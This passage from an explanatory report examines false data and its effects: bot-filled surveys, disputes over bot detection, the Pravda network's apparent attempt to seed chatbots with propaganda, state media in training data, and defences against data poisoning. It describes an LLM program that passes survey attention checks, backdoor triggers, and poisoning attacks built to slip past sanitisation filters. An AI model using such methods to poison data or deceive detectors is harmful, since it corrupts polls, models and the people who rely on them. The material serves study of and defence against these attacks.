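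The products' ratings and sales rose briefly. Once the sellers stopped paying for reviews, the share of one-star ratings increased, presumably because people who had trusted the fake reviews were disappointed. Amazon also removed many of the fake reviews, often months later. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's enforcement to separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising or discounts, and concluded that the fake reviews had themselves increased sales. This is one of the few measurements of how false data affected real buyers.

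### Answers from people who don't exist

Companies that run online surveys often pay a small amount per completed questionnaire, which gives people a reason to answer carelessly, repeatedly or with software. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found in an experiment that 12 percent of respondents under 30 in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure is practically zero. Another online poll, in 2023, suggested that a fifth of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to young Americans it had recruited at random by post, 3 percent agreed.

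Pew couldn't tell how many of the false respondents were bots. False respondents distorted results most for particular groups, such as young adults, perhaps because people who invent answers also invent an age that qualifies them for more surveys. False answers can then be only a few percent of the whole sample but a large share of the answers from one group.

Survey companies try to catch such respondents with attention checks, like an instruction to choose the second answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in surveys using a language model. Westwood gave it a made-up person's age, education and income, and it kept a record of its earlier answers and adjusted its typing and reading speed to fit that person. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks and cost about five cents per survey.

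Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false answers, depending on the poll, would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls taken before the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is 15 respondents, so 16 false ones can reverse it. That would shift the margin by only about one point, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of such a poll. Westwood showed that a program can pass the checks, but did not show that anyone has done this to a published poll.

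### How detectors recognise bots

Detectors look for several kinds of evidence, none of it conclusive.

Unusual behaviour is the most obvious sign of a bot. Few people play 636 songs a day or click at exactly the same interval for hours. But programmers can make bots pause and move the mouse, as the makers of Methbot did, and a shop worker who leaves music playing all day can look like a bot.

A visit's network address shows roughly where it came from. Requests from a data centre are suspicious because people seldom browse from one. Smith used virtual private networks, or VPNs, which relay traffic through other computers, to hide that he was running all his accounts from home. Many honest people also use VPNs, and a whole university may share a few addresses, so neither a VPN nor heavy traffic from one address proves fraud.

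New accounts are more suspicious than old ones, since attackers often create many at once. But attackers can also buy old accounts or let new ones age for a year, and many real people open accounts during an election or a disaster to join the discussion.

Coordination between accounts is harder to hide. A thousand accounts that post the same words within minutes, or always like the same posts, probably have something in common even if each looks normal by itself. But matching behavior doesn't establish that one operator controls them, because fans of a singer or members of a trade union also post the same text at the same time when asked.

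Detectors usually combine such signs into a score and flag any account above a threshold. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. Given 1,000 bots and 9,000 people, it flags 900 bots and 450 people, so one in three of the 1,350 flagged accounts belongs to a person. Where bots are rarer, that share is much higher.

| True share of bots | Accounts flagged out of 10,000 | Flagged accounts that are people |
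|---|---|---|
| 1% | 585 | 85% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 33% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 5% |

If 1 percent of accounts are bots, counting flagged accounts gives 5.9 percent, almost six times the true share. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. If f is the share of accounts flagged, r the share of bots the detector catches and q the share of people it wrongly flags, the true share of bots is (f − q)/(r − q). For the middle row, this is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10 percent. But the analyst has to know q for the accounts being studied, and it may be quite different for teenagers, pensioners and people writing in Turkish.

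A flag from such a detector is poor grounds for banning anyone, but the detector can still improve a measurement. In the shop with 10,000 people and 5,000 bots, it would remove 4,500 bots and 500 people. If the people it removes are as likely to buy as the others, 285 sales and 10,000 visits remain. The measured rate then rises from 2 percent to 2.85 percent, much closer to the true rate of 3 percent.

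### The dispute over bot scores

For years, researchers counting bots on Twitter mostly used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University. It compared an account with accounts that people had labelled as human or bot, and returned a score from 0 to 5. Many researchers chose a threshold and counted every account above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts that they knew to be either human or automated, collecting scores over three months. Botometer often labeled humans as bots and bots as humans, and it made more errors on accounts in German. Some accounts crossed the threshold between human and bot from one day to the next, and even a strict threshold didn't eliminate the errors.

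In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) manually checked hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion. They found no social bots among them, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people. They concluded that the studies had been investigating Botometer's false positives.

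Botometer's developers replied, in effect, that researchers were misusing the tool. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer warn that the score isn't the probability that an account is a bot, and that any threshold for labeling accounts as bots is somewhat arbitrary. They recommend comparing the distribution of scores between groups of accounts, checking a sample by hand, and using a separate score that ignores language for accounts that don't post in English.

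This advice is sensible, but it casts doubt on many published bot counts, which depended on a single threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil's method also has a weakness, because a person may mistake a well-made bot for a human. Their finding is therefore strongest for the accounts that clearly belonged to real people and weaker as evidence that no bots were present. Price's experiments and the work reported by MIT Sloan showed that the quality of the training data matters as well.

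The dispute reached a court in 2022, when Elon Musk was trying to back out of buying Twitter. His lawyers used Botometer to argue that a third of the accounts visible on the site were false or spam, while Twitter put the share among its daily users below 5 percent. Twitter answered that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's account as probably a bot. The two sides were counting different accounts, so both could have reported their figures honestly. Botometer stopped scoring current accounts in 2023 after Twitter restricted access to its data, so outsiders now depend more on commercial firms that seldom publish their error rates.

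### Outrage over a restaurant's logo

On 19 August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a logo without its picture of a man leaning on a barrel. Many people on X accused the company of betraying tradition, and it restored the old logo about a week later. Several firms that sell social-media monitoring then reported that bots had inflated the anger.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share judged automated or fake |
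|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 52,000 posts on X in the first 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | Boycott posts in the first 24 hours | 49% |
| PeakMetrics | Two million posts on X from 19 August to 5 September | 24% |
| Cyabra | Profiles taking part in the discussion | 21% |
| Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel | Critical activity in the first days | 32% to 37% |

PeakMetrics looked for signs of automation in each post and for coordination between posts. It found that 70 percent of boycott posts used identical wording and that some accounts repeated the same message 10 to 20 times. According to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, the firm counted every post it rated "likely" or more than likely to come from a bot. The consultants' figures come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that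 shapes opinions of real people* (2025).

The figures don't necessarily contradict each other, since they cover different periods and some count posts while another counts profiles. All of them depend on error rates that the published summaries don't give. If PeakMetrics' method catches 90 percent of automated posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, the true automated shares would be about 46 percent on the first day and 22 percent over the whole period. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of human posts, those shares would be about 35 and 6 percent. The higher error rate is possible, because people who post constantly about politics may well look automated. But a constant error rate couldn't explain why the flagged share was so much higher at the start, which is some evidence that automated posts were concentrated in the first day.

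Identical wording is limited evidence that posts are automated. If 70 percent of boycott posts were identical but only 49 percent looked automated, then PeakMetrics, by its own method, classified at least a fifth of the boycott posts as both identical and human. Gizmodo also reports only about 1,000 boycott posts on the first day, so the 49 percent amounts to about 490 posts.

Gizmodo's headline goes further than PeakMetrics, which found that people started the criticism and bots amplified it. Even if every bot flag was correct, people wrote about a million and a half of the two million posts. We can't tell how many of them would have posted without the bots. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis* reports 3,268 direct responses by genuine profiles to fake ones. That is a small number compared with two million posts, although people may also have read the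 fake posts without responding. Cyabra links the fake profiles to a 10.5 percent fall in the share price because their activity coincided with the fall. Real criticism peaked on the same days, so the timing can't separate its effect from that of the fake profiles.

Real customers did stay away. Axios' *Cracker Barrel logo backlash continues to hit sales* (2025) reports that restaurant visits were down 1 percent in early August, about 9 percent for the rest of the quarter and roughly 11 percent in the weeks after that. A weak market and kitchen changes that had made the food less consistent may explain part of the fall. Nearly half of the early posts looked automated, but a manager who concluded from this that customers didn't mind the logo would still probably have been wrong.

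## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anybody reads. The fake profiles in the Cracker Barrel dispute needed human readers to have any effect, but many researchers think the Pravda network's operators are publishing for chatbots. They disagree about whether this works. In one audit, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers, while in another a few weeks later, they supported such claims in a twentieth.

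### Millions of articles, few readers

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, studied the network from September to December 2023. According to its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), the network had at least 193 websites, which at first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the network began to target occupied Ukrainian territory, and then several Western countries that supported Ukraine. The sites repost and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, and produce no articles of their own.

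The network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reports that it expanded significantly in Europe within a few weeks. By early 2025, it had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites.

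The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project based it on a sample of sites that together published an average of about 20,000 articles every 48 hours. The sample left out some of the most active sites, so the true number of articles is probably higher. But many of the articles repeat the same story in different languages, so the number of separate stories is presumably far lower.

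Few people see the Pravda network's content. NewsGuard cites web-traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for the network's main English site, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers each.

The Pravda network publishes so much for so few readers that its intended target may be AI models. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard's evidence suggests that the network is doing what Dougan described, but doesn't show that he runs it.

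There are other explanations. VIGINUM described the network's automation and search-engine optimisation as ways to reach a wide audience. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, added that reposting helps Russian outlets get round sanctions. The network was also running before the invasion of February 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only that November, so influencing chatbots can hardly have been its original purpose, although the operators may have adopted that purpose later. The small readership may mean only that the sites failed to attract people. Software does the copying and translating, so a failed site costs little to keep running.

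### A third of answers or a twentieth

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as the claim that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. For each claim, its analysts wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request posing as a user who wanted to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The analysts put all 45 prompts to ten chatbots.

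For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025 with 13 prompts. They took five from NewsGuard and wrote three about claims that major media had widely debunked. The other five closely followed details in the network's own stories that no one had debunked because the names and places were so obscure. They ran each prompt four times on each chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 32 answers per prompt.

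| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the falsehood | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated a falsehood. In NewsGuard's audit, at most 56 of the 151 repetitions could have included a link to the network, and probably fewer did, because chatbots sometimes linked to it while debunking a claim. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used the network's pages without showing it. Even so, a good part of the 33 percent may have come from other sources. NewsGuard also writes that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots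 in its audit linked to 92 of them.

The prompts could explain much of the gap in repetitions. If chatbots repeated a falsehood in 5 percent of answers to neutral questions, 25 percent of answers to leading ones and 70 percent of answers to users trying to produce misinformation, the average would be 33 percent. Someone who asked a neutral question would still have only a 5 percent chance of getting the falsehood. These rates are invented, and the text of NewsGuard's report gives only the combined figure, so readers can't check how much the real rates differ.

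The two teams also coded answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with confidence or "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit answered that, according to an article on Pravda, Ukrainian fighters had "reportedly" burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard treats this as repeating the claim as fact. A coder looking for confirmation might well disagree, because the chatbot attributed the claim to a named source. However, a reader who doesn't know that source could easily believe the claim.

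Alyukov and colleagues go further and say that NewsGuard confused chatbot answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That doesn't fit NewsGuard's published scoring rules, which put answers of the second kind under "debunk". The researchers' complaint that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts is easier to support.

The choice of chatbots also affects the results. In the smaller audit, Gemini supported the falsehood in 13.5 percent of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases. The other three chatbots together did so in about 2 percent of theirs. NewsGuard tested versions of the same four chatbots and six others, but didn't publish separate results for each. If the shared four had repeated falsehoods only 5 percent of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to repeat them about 53 percent of the time to produce its overall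 figure. That rate seems too high for the choice of chatbots to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

Both audits tested few separate claims, 15 in one and at most 13 in the other, so their samples are effectively smaller than the number of answers suggests. In the later audit, three of the four chatbots gave the same kind of answer to a repeated prompt at least 96 percent of the time, so asking again added little information.

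The chatbots may also have improved between the two audits. NewsGuard's report named several of the false claims, and the coverage that followed gave search engines new pages debunking those claims. The later audit reused five of NewsGuard's prompts. Companies may have blocked the network's sites as well. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that by May some chatbots no longer cited them.

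Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter these claims, because both teams started from known falsehoods. In a July 2024 audit, NewsGuard had found nearly the same rate, 32 percent, for claims that Dougan had spread through fake local news sites. This suggests that NewsGuard's figure for the Pravda network depends at least as much on its audit method and chatbots' general weakness with such prompts as on anything particular to the network.

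### Data voids and an invented pilot

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of what they found. Where the links to the network appeared supports this.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers that linked to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in the network's stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers argue that if the grooming had worked, links to the network should have appeared for all types of prompt, but they appeared only where reliable pages were scarce. A user gets a false answer only by asking a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and only if the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, four used the links to support the falsehood. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation.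 The rest presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which is less reassuring.

Their test may set too high a bar for grooming, however, because planted pages also do best in data voids. Successful grooming would therefore produce much the same pattern of links as an accidental void. Their argument about intent is stronger. Someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, but the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

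The best reply from those who blame grooming is that people can create data voids on purpose. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, describes a Russian story about a Danish fighter pilot called Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in an air strike while training Ukrainians. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared, searches for the name turned up little except an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Two chatbots repeated the story as fact.

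Inventing a person creates an effective data void, because honest journalists have no reason to write about someone who doesn't exist. Debunkers can fill the void only after they notice the story. The pranksters of r/poisonai relied on the same weakness when they invented a death from rabies.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They also agree about well-covered events. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The two sides still disagree mostly about how often people ask about subjects where the network's pages have little competition, and only the chatbot companies have the records to answer that.

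Such subjects may be more common than the April audit suggests, because Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts. Sadeghi reports that tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots particularly likely to cite the network in Gaelic and several Nordic languages, which have fewer reliable pages.

Sadeghi also found that chatbots that had stopped citing the network still repeated the same claims, citing other Russian propaganda sites. She concludes that blocking the network's domains isn't enough, which seems right. But her finding also suggests that the chatbots didn't need the network to find those claims, since it only copies what others have published. To measure its own effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without its pages in the search index, and neither team did so. (NewsGuard sells data that helps AI companies filter out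 false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although this doesn't make its counts wrong.)

Both audits mainly provide evidence about retrieval. A chatbot that links to an article published last month has almost certainly found it through search. Neither team repeated its questions with search turned off, so the audits can't show whether any model had learned the network's claims in training.

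### From Common Crawl into a model

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for evidence that models were trained on the network's articles. It starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

This growth depends on the archive as well as the network. The English site had been publishing since 2023, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software began collecting many more of its pages because the software had started to rate the site as more valuable. Like ordinary news sites, the site also offers crawlers a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy.

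Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so the network's 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002 percent of a crawl that included them all. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. That may happen on obscure subjects, but nobody has measured it. In the experiments described earlier, a similarly small share of text changed small models' preferences, but all of that text pushed in the same direction on the same few subjects, whereas the network's pages cover everything its sources write about.

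DFRLab then tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised. This is a large open model from Meta without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced the rest of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

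The model had no search tool in this test, so it must have learned the text in training. This is better evidence of training on propaganda than anything in the chatbot audits. But DFRLab didn't test whether the model would support the claim if asked about the laboratories, and a model can recite a speech without presenting its contents as true in other answers. The article also came from RT, not the Pravda network. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so testing this model couldn't show how much of the network's material models have memorised.

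Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian campaign, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text that the researchers tried. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily get into a model. That is true in general, because Meta filters its data, but the model's failure to reproduce a page's text is weak evidence that the page wasn't in the training set.

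An experiment on a different model shows why. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) gave their model the first halves of 965 documents from its training data. The model's continuation overlapped substantially with the real second half in only 51 cases, most of which were computer code or translations. Their model is much smaller than Llama 405B, and larger models usually memorise more, but models evidently train on many pages they can't recite. The Doppelgänger pages may have appeared in Llama's training data too rarely for the model to memorise them.

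Technical accidents also affect what gets into training data. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent. Many of the sites' pages load the article text with a script, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so it saved empty pages. But the same firms' press releases were in plain text, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese television documentary almost word for word.

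DFRLab makes two broader claims that its evidence doesn't support. One is that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of very large models. The experiment behind this claim trained models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, whereas the Pravda network would have to change answers to ordinary questions on subjects that honest pages also cover. Common Crawl contains 160 times as many pages from the network as the 250 documents in the claim, but we can't infer from this that the network has changed any model's answers.

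In laboratory experiments, further training weakened backdoors and slants at a much lower cost than full retraining. This casts doubt on the other claim, that only a full and very expensive retraining can fix a model once harmful content is in its parameters. DFRLab itself says it used a base model because later training hides such material in chatbots, and so concedes that later training changes their answers.

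The claim is partly true. A developer can correct only the falsehoods it knows about, and corrective training may suppress a memorised text without erasing it. To be sure that certain pages have not influenced a model, a developer has to train it without them. But someone who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a known falsehood usually has easier options than retraining.

### State media in training data

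The Pravda network copies much of its material from state media, which also enter training data directly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked for state-owned or state-influenced outlets in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that developers use for training. It found 118 million articles in 114 languages and separated editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, from those whose content the state controls, such as RT.

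Among the English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. It rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets grew only slightly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent.

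The classification also affects the result. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. Under those labels, the US government's foreign broadcasters are classed as controlled, although they were rated independent in earlier years. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.

State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets produce more than half of these. A high share doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda, though. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state media supply 7.7 percent of the pages, all from independent broadcasters.

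Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving four language models state media articles to read before asking them, in several languages, which country various disputed territories belonged to. When a model read only state media from the country associated with the question's language, its answers varied more between languages. English-language articles, which states write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Giving the models articles from all the claimant countries together made their answers more consistent.

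State media lowered the models' accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. But accuracy meant agreement with Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia articles a built-in advantage. In the state media settings, the models also had only state media to draw on, whereas a chatbot that searches the whole web would normally find other sources too, at least on a well-known dispute.

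*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that state media change what models learn. The researchers identified Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the work, they found that further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The researchers could compare the same model before and after this training, which gives much stronger evidence that the training caused the change than an audit of a finished chatbot would.

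Waight and colleagues also audited commercial models, which answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. This result fits the training experiment but is weaker evidence by itself. Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides the share written by state media, including what censors remove and what ordinary people choose to say. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

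This influence may not count as data poisoning as defined here, because state newspapers were published for human readers long before language models existed, and their effect on models may be unintended. But it can shift a model's answers much as a deliberate campaign can. Waight and colleagues point to a resulting incentive for governments, since one that controls its media can influence AI systems in countries where it has no legal power over the companies that build them.

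### Leaving propaganda out

Developers can also filter out such material before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues removed pages in every language from blacklisted domains, including those of the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They describe this partly as a legal obligation.

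The developers still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered it by topic. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by shared words. They then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5 percent of all the Russian documents. They justify treating Russian differently by pointing out that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian text about the war mostly gives one side.

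Bergmanis and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this changed the model's answers. That would have required training a second model on the unfiltered data, and one training run had already taken about 1.5 million hours of processor time. They also didn't test systematically for political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Comparing two much smaller models would have taken less processor time and given at least a rough idea of the effect.

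The subject filter could also do some harm. It removes Russian-language articles about the war by exiled journalists as well as those by state media, so the model learns little about the war from Russian text. If a developer later adds retrieval, the model may have less knowledge of its own to counter a false page. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may also remove social and cultural nuances found in places such as forums.

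Lists of known propaganda domains miss many pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had people read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judge whether each supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative. A list of known propaganda domains caught only 35 percent of the pages that did. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69 percent were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Of the pages it flagged, 57 percent didn't support the narrative.

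These figures come from a different list than Tilde's and from searches made in January 2024, so they don't measure how well Tilde's filter works. A page can also support a narrative without stating a falsehood. One of the missed pages was a commentary in a German newspaper arguing that sanctions on Russia hurt Europe more than Russia, an opinion someone can hold without reading any propaganda. A filter that caught every such page would remove a lot of ordinary political debate from the training data.

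It is also hard to predict a model's answers from the side its developers support. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) put ten disputed Russian claims about the war to versions of one open model that developers had adapted for different language communities. When they asked in Russian, the version made for Russian users rejected the claims most strongly, and the version made for Ukrainian users rejected them least.

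## Defences and how well they work

Tilde used domain lists to remove data between collection and training. A defender can also act earlier, when records arrive, or later, by changing the training method, repairing the finished model or checking the pages it retrieves. Researchers have tested some of these measures thoroughly and others hardly at all. Tests are most informative when the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get past it.

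### When the data arrive

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it, and it usually relies on digital signatures. The publisher computes a hash of the dataset file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the file hasn't changed since. Carlini and colleagues found that hash checks already stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures in an image dataset. Signatures would also help with ship tracking, because only someone with the ship's key could then report its position.

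A signature can't show that an authentic record is true. The readings from the Paris thermometer came from Météo-France's station, so a signature on them would have been valid. A signature would also have been valid on a Wikipedia snapshot that contained a false edit made minutes earlier, or on the false tweet from the Associated Press's real account. Provenance may be more useful after an attack, when a service that has discovered a dishonest source can find every record from that source and retrain without them.

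Holding new data back for a while gives people time to notice false records. By one estimate, a one-day hold would catch about 90 percent of the Wikipedia edits that editors eventually reverse. That estimate depends on volunteers who read the articles, and nobody reads crossing times on a bridge in the same way. A delay also achieves little if the falsehood lasts longer than the hold, as when Wedgewood published fake polls for four months before it confessed.

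Limiting each source's weight requires no reviewers. Suppose 1,000 honest phones each report one bridge crossing a day and an attacker's phone reports 250, which makes the poisoning rate 20 percent. If the service counts only one crossing per phone per day, the rate falls to 0.1 percent. However, the limit also discards 29 of the 30 daily reports from a bus driver who crosses thirty times a day and knows the bridge well.

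The limit works only if creating an account takes money or effort, but a fee can drive away honest users too. If a ten-dollar fee makes half of the 1,000 honest users leave, an attacker can buy a majority for about $5,000 instead of about $10,000. A better requirement is something honest users do anyway, such as using the app for a month or driving near other phones.

### Removing what looks wrong

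Data sanitisation means removing suspicious records before training. NIST explains that it works because poisoned records typically differ from ordinary ones. In an early version, Cretu and colleagues trained many models on different parts of the data and took a majority vote. If a burst of false records affects only a few parts, the models trained on the other parts form the majority. An attacker could probably evade this defence by spreading the records over all the parts.

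Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct check for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), though NIST expands the acronym as Region of Non-Interest. The defender trains the model with and without a new record, compares the two versions on a small trusted set of correct examples, and leaves the record out if it makes the results worse. RONI caught the dictionary emails but missed those aimed at a rival's bid, probably because these cause errors only on messages that resemble the bid, and a trusted set is unlikely to contain any.

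RONI also tests records one at a time. With 95 honest crossings of four minutes, a single false record of forty minutes raises the average by 0.38 minutes, which the service might notice. A false record of six minutes raises it by only 0.02, so RONI would accept it, and then the other 854 that an attacker needs to raise the average to 5.8 minutes.

The trusted set is another weak point. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a new filter of this kind, cites a study in which five typical defences with trusted sets collapsed once less than 1 percent of the trusted set was poisoned. Picking the trusted records at random doesn't make them safe. If 1 percent of all the data is false, a random sample of 500 records has a more than 99 percent chance of including some of it, so somebody has to verify each record. *SAGE* also keeps the false records that the checkers find, and compares new data with both the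 verified records and the false ones.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

Many early poisoning attacks were not designed with defences in mind. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that common filters stopped all the older attacks they tested. They then designed new attacks to get past five filters, each of which scores every record and discards the worst-scoring 5 percent of each class.

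Two of the filters discard records far from the centre of their class, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two classes' centres. A third trains a model on all the data and discards the records that fit it worst. A fourth finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation and discards records that they describe poorly. The last discards records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

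An attacker can defeat the last filter by crowding the false records together. If the attacker files six identical crossings, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so none looks isolated, however odd the crossing is. Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker can place all the false records at two points without weakening the attack.

Crowding doesn't get false records past the filters that measure distance from the centre, because 3 percent of the records hardly move the centre. To evade these filters, the attacker's program treats each filter's limit as a constraint and searches for the most harmful records that satisfy it. The filter based on poor fit is harder to evade, because the attacker doesn't know which records will fit badly until the model has been trained. Koh and colleagues therefore first chose "decoy" parameters, which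 describe a bad model that still fits the honest data fairly well. Then they searched for false records that fit the decoy and pull training towards it. If the attack works, the false records fit the trained model well and the filter keeps them, much as it would have kept the ten false rainfall records.

| Data | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison, behind whichever filter worked best |
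|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST digits (1 or 7) | About 1% | Hardly changed |

The filters discarded more records than the attacker had added, but most of the discarded records were legitimate. The filters did protect the MNIST digits, where the two classes are easy to separate. Steinhardt and colleagues had shown a year earlier that, with the two distance filters in place, no attack with so few false records could do much harm on that dataset. Sanitisation can therefore work against an informed attacker, but whether it does depends heavily on the data.

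The attacker in these tests had a copy of the honest training data, the test data and the training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the training method without adjusting the attack, the attack generally still worked, although the filter based on poor fit became more effective. They tested only linear classifiers. A person might have found some of the false records strange, and a search for near-identical records, which wasn't among the five filters, might also catch those that were crowded together, at least until attackers spread them out a little. One of the attacks took only 27 seconds to compute records that raised the spam filter's error to 17 percent.

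*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for malware detectors, which it poisoned with valid program files labelled by antivirus software, as in the disputed Kaspersky case. The defences included a vote among five models trained on separate parts of the data, and filters that removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class. Some defences helped in particular cases, but average attack success stayed between 82 and 87 percent. The vote's failure is consistent with the partition certificates, because a vote among five models can protect an answer against at most two added records.

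### A preference that filters couldn't find

The spectral signatures method filters data using a neural network's internal representation of it. The network turns each record into a long list of numbers, and records that share a trigger tend to be shifted in a common direction, like the coordinated outliers that Diakonikolas and Kane describe. The method finds them with much the same variance test. It works only if the false records are a minority and have something in common that the network represents.

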